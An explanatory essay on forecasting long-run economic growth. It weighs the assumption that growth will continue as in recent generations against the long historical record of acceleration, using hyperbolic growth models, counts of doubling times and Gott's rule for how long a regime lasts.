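# Forecasting Long-Run Economic Growth: The Assumption That the Future Will Be Like the Recent Past, and the Evidence of Past Acceleration

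## Growth rates, doubling times and the two records a forecaster must reconcile

Long-run growth forecasting means estimating how much the world economy will produce fifty or a hundred years from now. Climate modellers rely on these estimates, as do funders who want to know how different the world of 2100 could be. Forecasters usually predict gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. The national equivalent is gross domestic product. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so output doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth and 23 years at 3%.

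Two historical records support different forecasts of long-run growth. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, puts the average growth of US output per person since 1820 at 1.7% a year. At that rate output per person doubles about every 41 years, or nearly five times in two centuries, for a 29-fold rise. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier, the countries with the highest levels of technology and output per person. Frontier growth is the growth of output per person in these countries, as distinct from the faster catch-up growth of poorer countries that adopt what the frontier already has.

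The other record is much longer. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's (2020) plain-language companion to the paper, puts world output at 74 trillion dollars in 2019, twice the figure for 2000. (These are 1990 dollars at purchasing-power parity, which compares countries by what money buys in each rather than by exchange rates.) Doubling in 19 years means growth of about 3.7% a year, far faster than at any time in the ancient or medieval world. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists the doublings since the year 0, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first took about 1,000 years, the next about 600, and later ones 200, 100 and 40. A thousand-year doubling is growth of 0.07% a year, or some 3.5% over a fifty-year life. The quickest doubling on the list took 15 years and ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after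 that more than 20. These recent doublings are somewhat slower than in Roodman's data because Christiano used a version of DeLong's series that makes no allowance for new kinds of goods.

If the American growth record is extended to 2100, output per person a little more than triples. Extending the trend of shrinking doubling times gives a far larger result. *1960* (2019), an essay by Scott Alexander, plots doubling times against dates and gets a nearly straight line that was heading for zero in the early 21st century, at which point output would be infinite.

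Everyone who looks at this evidence already has a prior, which is the probability they give to an outcome before weighing the evidence for it. Many people assume, often without noticing, that future growth will be like growth in the last few generations. This is the recent-past prior, and the question is how much the longer record should change the mind of someone who holds it.

### Total output and output per person

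The two records conflict partly because the American figure is output per person and the world figure is total output. Total output grows at roughly the sum of the growth rates of output per person and population. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, as Roodman notes. If output per person had grown at a steady 1.7% a year, its long-run rate, growth of total US output would still have fallen by nearly half, from about 4.6% a year to about 2.4%, and the doubling time of total output would have risen from 15 years to 29.

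Economists commonly divide growth in gross world product (GWP) into frontier growth per person, catch-up growth and population growth, as Tom Davidson, who was Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). A forecaster can therefore expect frontier growth to continue at its past rate and still expect world output to grow more slowly. Catch-up growth ends when a country has caught up, and the United Nations projects slower population growth through the century even in its high variant. Roodman puts the resulting conventional expectation for GWP growth at 2.5% a year or less, well below the rate of the last two decades.

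Until about 1800, GWP grew mainly because population did, since most people lived barely above subsistence. Roodman's starting figure of 1.6 billion dollars for 10,000 BCE is simply 4 million people times 400 dollars each. One might conclude that the two records never conflicted, and that they seem to only when a reader confuses population, which accelerated, with living standards at the frontier, which grew steadily.

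Davidson also finds rising growth rates in long series of output per person for the United States, England and France. Any series that stays near subsistence for thousands of years and ends at around 2% growth must have accelerated at some point. Compared with total output, though, more of the acceleration in output per person probably falls in the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. This makes it easier to argue that growth stepped up once and has no general tendency to do so again.

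The best measure to forecast depends on the purpose. Output per person better reflects living standards. Roodman chose total output because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate, which in his account made growth speed up.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Write $y$ for output and $t$ for time in years. Exponential growth obeys the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y$$

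Here the growth rate, which is $dy/dt$ divided by $y$, equals the constant $s$ however large the economy becomes. The doubling time never changes. Hyperbolic growth obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}, \qquad B > 0$$

Dividing by $y$ gives a growth rate of $s\,y^{B}$, which rises with output when $B$ is positive. The exponent $B$, called the scale effect, sets how strongly the growth rate responds to output. Output has to double for the growth rate to double if $B = 1$, and quadruple if $B = 0.5$. If $B = 0$, the equation is exponential again. Some authors use the word "hyperbolic" only for $B = 1$, but it is more useful to apply it to every positive $B$, because the odd behaviour described below appears in all those cases.

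One reason to expect growth rates to depend to some extent on size is that people affect each other. Roodman traces this argument to a 1960 article in *Science* on world population by Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. Exponential growth requires no interaction between the parts of a system. For example, two separate populations that each grow at 2% make up one larger population that grows at 2%. But people compete for land and other limited resources, which slows growth as numbers rise, and they copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. A positive $B$ means that copying has the larger effect.

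The odd behaviour is that hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. With $y_0$ for output today, the solution of the equation is

$$y(t) = \left(y_0^{-B} - sBt\right)^{-1/B}$$

The quantity in brackets falls at a constant pace. When it hits zero, $y$ is infinite, and this happens at

$$t_c = \frac{y_0^{-B}}{sB} = \frac{1}{B\,g_0}$$

where $g_0 = s\,y_0^{B}$ is today's growth rate. So the time to infinity is one divided by the product of the scale effect and the current growth rate. Take $B = 0.5$, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimates from GWP since 10,000 BCE, and growth of 3% a year. Then $t_c = 1/(0.5 \times 0.03)$, or about 67 years. With $B = 1$ it would be 33 years, and with $B = 0.1$ it would be 333, too far off to matter much to a forecast for this century.

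In the worked case, output can double infinitely often in 67 years because each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. An endless series of terms that shrink by a fixed proportion has a finite sum, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one.

Here are both kinds of growth from the same start at 3% a year, with today's output as 1:

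| Years from now | Output, exponential | Growth rate, hyperbolic ($B = 0.5$) | Output, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 2.7 | 6% | 4 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 12% | 16 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 30% | 100 |
| 67 | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

The growth rate doubles each time half of the remaining time has passed, so most of the acceleration comes near the end. At 30% a year, the threshold above which Davidson calls growth explosive, output doubles in under three years. After the first ten years, however, the hyperbolic economy is growing at only 3.5% and is about 2.5% larger than the exponential one. An ordinary recession could hide a gap of that size, so a forecaster needs much more than a decade or two of data to choose between the two equations.

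### What the infinity means

The date $t_c$ is the latest date at which the equation could still describe the economy, not a forecast, and in practice the equation must fail sooner. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated a date for infinite population, Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman points out, had fallen by half by 2020. Extrapolations of GWP have also produced dates that failed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated from different periods of history, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 put the divergence in the later part of the 20th century. Output kept growing, but the acceleration slowed and then reversed.

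Roodman takes an infinity to mark the edge of the conditions in which a model is accurate, beyond which some factor the model neglects begins to matter. One such factor may be delay. The calculus treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that reach the whole world at once, but real inventions take time to spread, and any such lag keeps output finite, though it could still be enormous. Another candidate is natural resources. When Roodman added a depletable stock of them to a simulated economy, output shot up and then collapsed.

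The absurdity of infinite output shows that the curve must break, but not when. In the table, growth reaches 12% a year 17 years before output becomes infinite, and the equation could fail as early as next year or only after growth has passed that rate. Growth can also accelerate forever while output stays finite on every date, as in a model of population and technology that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988. The absurdity of infinite output is therefore not a reason to reject 6% growth, or even 30%.

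### Three positions

People who have looked at both records tend to take one of three positions. The easiest way to compare them is by the probability they imply that, before 2100, world output will begin at least ten years of growth at 6% a year or more, about twice its present rate. None of the positions has an agreed probability, so the ones given here are only rough.

Someone who holds firmly to the recent-past prior expects growth to continue much as it has for a few generations, or to slow, and would give the doubling a probability of less than 5%. Someone who thinks history makes renewed acceleration a real possibility, but not the expected outcome, could give it anything from about 15% to 60%. Christiano calls this view "maybe, maybe not" in his reply to Ben Garfinkel's sceptical essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Someone confident that the long pattern of acceleration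 will resume would give the doubling 90% or more.

These match fairly closely what Davidson calls the standard story, the ignorance story and the explosive growth story. He also gives figures for checking the percentages. In a 2018 survey by Christensen, experts' forecasts of growth in world output per person up to 2100 fitted a normal distribution with a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 points. An average of 5% would be about 2.6 standard deviations above that mean, so the chance of averaging at least that much is under 1%. But the survey covered average growth over the whole period, and a single fast decade near the end is much more likely, so "less than 5%" seems a fairer reading of the recent-past prior than "less than 1%".

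Taken literally, the curve that Roodman fitted to the long record makes explosive economic growth this century almost certain, but he does not take it literally.

Davidson's tentative odds fall in between. He gives about 30% to explosive growth, meaning a period of more than ten years, beginning before 2100, in which world output per person grows at over 30% a year. He gives another 8% to growth above 5% that never becomes explosive, which makes 38% for something close to the doubling described above. He adds that on another day he might put explosive growth as low as 15% or as high as 60%. His figure depends heavily on a theory of growth and on when AI might replace human workers, rather than on an assumption of ignorance, but the result falls in the same range. His largest single probability, about 40%, goes to growth below its recent range, so he is far from the recent-past prior even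 though he considers a slowdown the most likely outcome.

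## Writing down the forecast that assumes continuity, and what supports it

People who expect future growth to resemble the recent past seldom put a number on it, which makes their forecast hard to test. The forecast needs a central estimate and a range, first for output per person at the frontier and then for gross world product (GWP).

### Frontier growth

Müller, Stock and Watson provide a detailed statistical version of this forecast in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (2019; published in a journal in 2022). They took output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and filtered out fluctuations shorter than about 14 years, which removes recessions and booms. They then divided the remainder into a factor common to all countries and each country's distance from that factor. They tied the common factor closely to the average of the OECD, a group of mostly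 rich countries, so it can stand in for the frontier. The factor's growth rate can drift over time. Running the model forward gives a probability distribution of future paths for output per person.

In the median path, the frontier grows at 1.9% a year for the next century, and there is a two-thirds chance that the average falls between 0.9% and 2.7%. Over a century, output per person would rise about 2.5-fold at the low end of that range and about 14-fold at the high end. So even someone who fully accepts that the next hundred years will be like the last 118 should still be unsure of future output per person by a factor of nearly six.

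Much of the width of the forecast range comes from an assumption about how far the underlying growth rate can drift. A century of data contains very little information about this, and fitting the model barely changed the economists' initial estimate of the drift. When they assumed more drift, the range widened. The median also fell, because the model then gave more weight to the slower growth of rich countries in the last 25 years of the data.

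Surveys of experts give similar central forecasts. The 2018 survey that Davidson used had a mean of 2.06% a year. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared that survey with a statistical estimate and found that both implied much more uncertainty than studies of climate damage had assumed.

Rennert, Prest, Pizer and their co-authors (2021) needed growth forecasts to 2300 to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. They interviewed ten specialists in economic growth for about two hours each. Each expert gave a median and four other percentiles for OECD output per person in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The experts also answered eleven questions whose answers the interviewers already knew, so that the better-calibrated experts could be given more weight in the combined forecast.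 Most of the experts' median forecasts were for slower growth than in the past hundred years. The combined distribution for long-run growth ran from -0.6% a year at the 1st percentile to 4.4% at the 99th. Experts most often gave rapid technological progress as the reason for high growth, and climate change as the reason for low growth.

Rennert and colleagues then used these answers to adjust the Müller model. They dropped its most extreme paths, such as those that average more than 5% growth a year until 2300, partly because no country has ever grown so fast for so long. They also excluded one expert's answers, which allowed for events that would end civilisation. Both choices are defensible for a government estimate of carbon damages. But the resulting range is not evidence that unprecedented growth is unlikely, because they removed some of the unprecedented cases before calculating it.

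### Gross world product

Roodman describes a conventional forecast of GWP growth of 2.5% a year or less. It adds the frontier's growth in output per person, 1.7% a year, to population growth, which falls from about 1% now to 0.7% by 2100 in the United Nations' high variant. The sum in 2100 is 2.4%, provided that poorer countries have finished catching up by then, as Japan did.

Later estimates can be combined in the same way. Müller and colleagues put growth in world output per person at 2.0% a year over the next century, with a two-thirds range of 1.1% to 3.0%. This is slightly above the frontier's rate because they expect poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. In the median projection that Rennert and colleagues use, population peaks at slightly over 10 billion late this century, with average growth of about 0.3% a year. Adding the two rates gives GWP growth of about 2.3% a year,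 with a range of 1.4% to 3.3%. The true range should be somewhat wider, because this calculation ignores uncertainty about population.

| | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier output per person, growth a year | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Frontier output per person after 75 years (today = 1) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| GWP, growth a year | 1.4% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GWP after 75 years (today = 1) | 2.8 | 5.5 | 11 |

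This forecast is the recent-past prior used in the rest of the discussion. It implies that growth at the frontier continues at its old rate, while GWP growth slows from its 2000–2019 rate of 3.7% a year.

Official forecasts are close to these figures or lower. The US Social Security Administration projects growth 75 years ahead to work out whether it can pay future pensions. These projections do not come from a formal economic model, according to NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, but Lunsford and West (2023) found that the statistical models with the best record gave very similar forecasts for output per person and productivity. In International Futures, a large simulation model, world output grows by an average of 2.3% a year up to 2030 and then by less than 2% for the rest of the century, according to *Modeling transformational policy pathways on low growth and negative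 growth scenarios*.

Expectations about artificial intelligence have so far changed growth forecasts only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Government and private forecasters typically expected total US output to grow at 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, while the median respondent in every surveyed group expected 2.5%. When asked to suppose that AI systems would surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts raised their forecast to around 4%, which is high for the United States but has precedents.

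### The American trend since 1880

The best evidence for continuity is an exercise by Charles Jones (1995). *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* tests theories in which a lasting change in investment, education or research permanently changes the growth rate. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who had modern historical data and wanted to forecast US output per person in 1987. This economist plots output per person from 1880 to 1929 on a logarithmic scale, where constant growth appears as a straight line, then draws the best-fitting line and extends it by 58 years.

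The forecast is only about 5% too high, an error of less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Growth averaged 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987, despite the Depression, a world war and an almost complete change in what Americans produced. From 1950 to 1987 it averaged 1.91%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate before 1929. Jones also ran four tests for a trend or a lasting shift in the growth rate and found neither.

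But his confidence intervals are very wide. Annual growth varied so much that the 95% interval for the change between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, so the tests alone cannot exclude a doubling of the underlying rate. The simple extended line is more persuasive here than the formal tests. His standard errors imply that growth in a typical year was about 4 percentage points away from its average. If each of those deviations had moved output permanently, 58 years of them would usually have made the line miss by around 30%. A miss of 5% may be luck, but it is easier to explain if the American economy tended to return to its old path after a shock.

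The trend looks less exact over other periods. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) reports growth of 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s, and 1.74% from 1970 to 1994. Jones calls a constant trend "only an approximation". These differences are small for a forecast of the whole century. Output per person rises 3.7-fold in 75 years at 1.75%, and 5.1-fold at 2.20%.

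A more serious problem is that the United States is a favourable case. Economists use it to represent the frontier partly because they know how the 20th century turned out. Jones repeated his tests on 14 other rich countries, with data from 1900, and got mixed results. Average growth was significantly higher after the Second World War than before 1929 in Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Growth declined after 1950 in several countries, including Japan and Germany. Jones suggests that new factories and buildings had unusually high returns while most of these economies were rebuilding after the war, and that the effect wore off as they recovered. That may well be right, but a forecaster in Tokyo in 1929 could not have used this explanation. Equitable Growth's *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts* (2015) similarly finds that simple projections of US output made at different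 dates since the 1890s vary little until about 2000, and that other countries had no such stability.

Forecasts that assumed continuity would also have done badly for the world as a whole. DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, puts world output per person at 175 dollars in 1500, 250 in 1800, 850 in 1900 and 8,175 in 2000, in year-2000 dollars. A forecaster in 1800 who extended the pace of the previous three centuries would have expected output per person to rise about 13% by 1900, but it more than tripled. A forecaster in 1900 who extended the pace of the 19th century would have expected it to more than triple again by 2000, but it rose almost ten-fold. The early figures are rough and the later growth includes a good deal of catch-up, so this is not a clean test of frontier growth. But both forecasts would have been too low, by far more than poor data alone could explain. Jones's result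 is strong evidence that frontier growth was steady after 1880, but much weaker evidence that we should expect steady growth in general.

### How much of the recent past to average

Even someone who accepts continuity has to decide which years to continue. Very short windows do badly. Economic Policy Institute's *Do not try to nowcast productivity growth* reproduces a calculation by the economist Jason Furman, who used past growth in US output per hour of work to forecast the next five years and measured the average error:

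| Years of past growth averaged | Average error, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.59 |

A forty-year window works best, but there is almost no difference between three years and twenty. Even the best window leaves an error of 0.6 percentage points, which is large when growth is around 2%.

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Trend TFP Growth in the United States*, reach a similar conclusion with a more refined method. They study total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. They separate the trend from short-lived noise and find that trend TFP growth in the US business sector fell steadily from 1.5% a year to 1.0% over fifty years. Yet the recent trend was a poor guide to TFP growth in the medium term. A forecaster who sees productivity growth slow therefore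 has little reason to assume that it will stay at the new rate or keep falling.

More complicated methods do not seem to reduce forecast errors. *Acknowledging Uncertainty in Economic Forecasting* cites as evidence the M-competitions, a series of contests between forecasting methods. Those contests test forecasts of a few years at most, so they offer only loose guidance for forecasts that span a century.

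Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested simple methods over much longer horizons. For output per person they had data on 17 countries from the 1870s to 2020. They fitted each model to 48 years of data, forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. Each forecast came with a range that should contain the true result 68% of the time. One of the better models assumes that growth returns from its latest value to its long-run average. For output per person, the correlation between one year's growth and the next's is only about 0.24, so an unusually good year has almost no effect on the forecast after three years. Across all the relatively stable variables they tested, which included output per person, inflation and population growth, half of this model's actual success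 rates fell between 61% and 80% at 10 years and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. At 50 years no model was well calibrated.

That last result matters most for forecasts of the century, but it is hard to interpret because the 50-year forecasts all fall between 1919 and 2020. That period contains only two separate half-centuries, and the first includes the Depression and a world war. The failure therefore does not show that continuity is a bad assumption over 50 years, but it does mean that the ranges in the forecast above have no good track record at the horizon where people want to use them.

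Professional forecasters tend to lean on recent years. In a 2019 article for the IMF, Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara looked at forecasts of growth six to ten years ahead for 38 countries that produce about 90% of world output. The average forecast rose from 3.0% to 3.4% between 1998 and 2007, as the world economy boomed, and forecasters cut it repeatedly after the financial crisis. These long-range forecasts were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 points for forecasts three years ahead. The crisis and its aftermath dominate the sample, but the economists cite earlier work by Ho and Mauro that found the same optimism more widely.

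Most of these are forecasts for individual countries, and country growth behaves differently from frontier growth. Müller and colleagues find that a single country can grow fast for decades and then stall, a pattern the economist Lant Pritchett called episodic. To account for this, their model pulls each country slowly toward its usual position relative to the frontier. The median forecast for Singapore, the second-richest country in 2017, is only 1.4% growth a year for a century. China's forecast growth slows to the frontier's rate. The pull is weak, so a country typically takes 200 years or more to close half the distance to its usual position. When Müller and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 1977 and checked it against the following decades, it was too optimistic about many countries.

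Forecasters can therefore correct for a boom in one country by comparing it with the frontier. But they can compare the frontier's recent growth only with its own past, and the result depends on how much of that past they include.

### Why the assumption goes unstated

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls the usual outlook "Business As Usual". In this outlook, the world economy grows a few percent a year, and change is noticeable but people can keep up with it. Everyone alive has lived in roughly this world. Karnofsky plots the same historical data on two charts. The first starts in 1950 and uses a logarithmic scale. World output on it is close to a straight line, and the natural way to continue it is to extend it as a straight line. Someone who has seen only this chart can do so without noticing that they are assuming growth will continue at the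 same rate. The second chart starts in 5000 BCE. Its line is almost flat until it turns steeply upward near the end, and it is not obvious how to continue it.

In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano accepts that extending the long acceleration is speculative, but he thinks extending the last forty years of slowing growth indefinitely is more speculative. He writes that having lived through a trend makes extending it "feel more like common sense" but does not make the trend a better guide.

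Christiano is right that familiarity is not evidence, but a recent trend can still be a better guide because the recent economy resembles the future one more closely than a medieval economy does. A reader who replied to his post made two further points. The first was that the OECD and the accountancy firm PwC projected that growth would decline up to 2050. The second was that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from around 6% to about 3.5%, whereas earlier in history growth had almost always sped up over three doublings. On that reading, the fastest growth may already be in the past. The first point is weak if the forecasters themselves assumed that the future would resemble the recent past, because their projections would then only repeat that assumption. The second draws on the long historical record, which is the kind of argument needed to defend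 the assumption.

People may also prefer forecasts of constant growth to forecasts of accelerating growth partly because of what psychologists call exponential growth bias, a tendency to underestimate how quickly a compounding quantity rises. At 2% a year, for example, output rises 7.2-fold in a century, but someone who added 2% of the starting level each year would expect it to triple. This bias cannot be the whole explanation, because it makes a forecast of accelerating growth hard to believe but should also make the conventional forecast seem surprisingly high.

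### How long constant growth can last

Growth at the present rate must end eventually, and Karnofsky gives a simple calculation of when. At 2% a year the economy would double about 234 times in 8,200 years, which makes it

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

times its present size. Karnofsky estimates that the Milky Way has fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms. Nobody could leave the galaxy in the time available, since even light would need far longer than 8,200 years to cross it. The economy would therefore have to produce several times today's entire world output for every atom within reach.

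One might object that output measures value, not matter, and that a better film or medicine need not use more atoms. Karnofsky accepts that an economy could conceivably keep growing this way, but says it would require far more radical change than anything in history, and he would not bet on it. He also cites a similar calculation for energy, which reaches its limit sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need all the sun's energy within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

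These calculations rule out constant growth forever, but they have almost no bearing on the period up to 2100. A century of 2% growth uses up about three of the 234 doublings. If we knew only that growth had to change in the next 82 centuries, with each equally likely, the chance of a change in any particular century would be just over 1%. The limit does not prevent faster growth this century either. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could double every year for up to 250 years before reaching the same limit.

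His argument for expecting a change sooner depends on how recent the present growth rate is. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted only about two centuries. Suppose today is a random moment in the life of this regime, and we know only its age. The chance that it survives another 75 years is then 200/275, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that it ends before 2100. The assumption of a random moment is crude, and anyone who thinks frontier growth is steady for some lasting reason would put the chance of an end lower. The 27% also covers every way the regime could end. Karnofsky lists stagnation and collapse alongside explosive growth, and the regime's age gives no reason to favour one over the others.

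## Choosing the stretch of history and counting accelerations

The 27% chance that the present growth regime ends before 2100 came from counting years. A forecaster can also count doublings of output, which gives a very different estimate of how often growth speeds up. On the list in *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy doubled three times from the year 0 to 1765 and has doubled about seven times since. Measured in years, the record is mostly slow growth with a short burst of acceleration near the end, while counting doublings gives the period since 1765 more than half the weight. The acceleration itself shows up either way. Scott Alexander, in *1960*, found a similar pattern whether he plotted doubling times against dates or against output.

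### Each doubling as one trial

Christiano prefers doublings because the time until a large acceleration seems to depend on how fast the economy is already growing. He imagines someone in 10,000 BCE who wants to predict when people will go to space, cure a disease or automate fishing. The answer is about the same for each goal, because nearly all of the wait is for the Industrial Revolution. By his figure the economy was then doubling every 4,000 years, so a guess of "a few doublings from now" would have been close to the right date. He makes the same guess today, and expects the economy to be doubling every few years within roughly 20 to 80 years.

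The ancient guess of three 4,000-year doublings gives the right date only because most of the actual doublings were much shorter. In DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), the source of Christiano's figures, output doubles about eight times between 10,000 BCE and 1750. The general idea is still reasonable. An economy's tools and institutions probably change by a broadly similar amount in each doubling of output, whether it takes 40 years or 600, so the chance that something speeds up growth may be similar too. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano therefore proposed giving each future doubling a substantial probability of acceleration, based on how often growth accelerated in the past. He added that decades of slow growth should raise the probability of stagnation.

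To calculate such a base rate, we need to define an acceleration. Suppose it means that output doubles in half the time of the previous doubling, or less:

| Doubling ended in | Length in years | Share of the previous length | Halved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | | |
| 1570 | 600 | 60% | no |
| 1765 | 200 | 33% | yes |
| 1860 | 100 | 50% | yes |
| 1900 | 40 | 40% | yes |
| 1940 | 40 | 100% | no |
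| 1960 | 20 | 50% | yes |
| 1975 | 15 | 75% | no |
| 1995 | 20 | 133% | no |
| unfinished when Christiano wrote | over 20 | over 100% | no |

The doubling time halved in four of nine comparisons, but in only one of the last five. If each doubling has the same chance $p$ of bringing a halving, the chance of at least one in the next three is

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

With $p = 4/9$ this is 83%, and with $p = 1/5$ it is 49%. Three doublings would take until about 2100 if growth averaged 2.8% a year. At the conventional forecast of 2.3%, only about two and a half doublings would fit by then, which lowers the results to 76% and 42%.

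If the doubling time of output halved from today's roughly 24 years, growth would be nearly 6% a year, about the threshold used in the earlier comparison of the three positions. But the doubling time could also halve without growth reaching that threshold. If growth first slowed until output took 40 years to double, halving that time would raise growth only to 3.5% a year.

Counting the same four halvings in years gives a very different result. Four in 2,026 years is about one every 500 years, and at that rate the chance of another by 2100 is 14%. But the halvings were not spread evenly. All four fall in the last 456 years, even if we date the first from 1570, when the faster doubling began. Four years chosen at random since the year 0 would all fall that late about once in 400 tries. A constant chance per year therefore describes the whole record poorly, and Christiano's unit describes it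 much better.

### Whether the trials are independent

The formula treats the doublings as independent trials with the same probability $p$. Even if they were, there are too few of them to estimate $p$ precisely. With one success in five trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from 0.5% to 72%. The chance of at least one halving in three doublings could then be from 1.5% to 98%.

The halvings also seem to cluster. Christiano's list begins in the year 0, but DeLong's table goes back much further. Working backwards from year 1 gives earlier doublings of about 820, 680, 910 and 1,020 years, the earliest of which began around 3400 BCE. None of these brought a halving, and neither did the thousand-year doubling that followed. Including them gives four halvings in 13 comparisons and reduces the 83% to 67%.

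On this longer list, all four halvings fall within five consecutive comparisons. If they were scattered at random among the 13, that would happen about 5% of the time. I would not treat this as a proper statistical test, because the pattern was visible before anyone calculated its probability. But we should expect clustering if the halvings had a common cause, such as industry spreading from one country to the next.

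Clustering can change the forecast in two ways. First, the chance of an acceleration may depend on whether growth has sped up recently. On the longer list, a comparison without a halving was followed by one with a halving in two cases out of eight. Since the last three comparisons had no halving, the relevant rate might be 25% per doubling, which gives a 58% chance over three doublings. Second, the whole burst between 1570 and 1960 may have been one event. The record would then contain one acceleration in 13 comparisons, and the chance over three doublings would be 21%. Including the start of farming, when the doubling time fell from tens of thousands of years to about 1,300, makes it two events in 15 comparisons and raises the chance to 35%.

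The same historical figures can support 21% or 67%, depending on whether the Industrial Revolution and its spread count as one acceleration or four. The right count depends on what caused the accelerations.

### How DeLong's series affects the count

Few alternatives to DeLong's figures exist. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), from the research notes for the book *What We Owe the Future*, lists only DeLong's series and the Maddison Project as serious attempts to estimate world output over the very long run.

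DeLong's paper contains more than one version of world output. Standard estimates value past production at recent prices, so they leave out the benefit of being able to buy new kinds of goods. DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on goods unknown in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by a further factor of four, which he called "somewhat arbitrary". He also published figures without this adjustment, labelled "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued that standard measures understate growth.

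Christiano used the unadjusted figures. When a reader questioned his numbers, he explained that he trusted them more for comparisons with the distant past, and that they might be more relevant to explosive growth. He acknowledged that he had not checked the estimates closely and that DeLong preferred the adjusted version.

The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800. Interpolating between the dates in DeLong's adjusted table gives output doubling times of about 1,000, 570, 200, 68, 42, 26, 29, 22, 13, 14 and 18 years. The last of these doublings ended around 1997, and output has doubled again since, more slowly. The doubling time fell by at least half in only two of the 11 comparisons between consecutive doublings. At that rate, the chance of at least one such fall in the next three comparisons is 45%.

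Growth accelerated no less on the adjusted figures than on Christiano's list. The doubling time fell from 1,000 years to 13 on the adjusted figures and to 15 on the list, and either fall is equivalent to about six successive halvings. But the adjusted figures spread the acceleration over more doublings, so fewer steps are large enough to count. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and it makes the count sensitive to changes in the figures.

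Rounding also affects the count. In the unrounded figures, the doubling that ended in 1940 took about 38 years and the next took slightly over 20, which just misses a halving. That lowers the count to three halvings in nine, which implies a 70% chance of at least one over three doublings. The count for the last five drops to zero, but five cases are too few to conclude that another halving is impossible. The usual correction, Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After five doublings without a halving, it gives a one-third chance of at least one in the next three.

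The count also depends on how reliable the figures for the middle of the series are. DeLong filled the gap between about 1500 and 1850 by inferring output from population growth (Hanson 2000), and two of the four halvings fall mostly within that gap.

### Estimating the end of a regime from its age

A forecaster who distrusts the ancient figures can use the age of the present regime instead, as the 27% estimate did. Gott (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, proposed the general rule behind that calculation. If we observe something of age $T$ at a random moment in its life, the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The regime ends within the next $t$ years if that share is greater than $T/(T+t)$, so

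$$P(\text{end within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The 27% chance that the present growth regime ends in the 74 years to 2100 assumes the regime is a round 200 years old. Dating it from 1820, when Roodman's American record begins, lowers the chance only to 74/280, or 26%. If the regime began in 1960, when the last halving on Christiano's list ended, it is 66 years old and the chance is 74/140, or 53%.

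Counting in doublings makes little difference here. World output has doubled about 6.7 times since 1820 and 3.2 times since 1960. If it doubles three more times before 2100, the rule gives 31% with the 1820 start and 48% with the 1960 start. The starting date has a much larger effect, and the rule doesn't specify which one to use.

Gott's formula gives a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its past duration to 39 times that duration. For the growth regime that began in 1820, the range is about five to 8,000 years, so the regime's age is little help in predicting when it will end.

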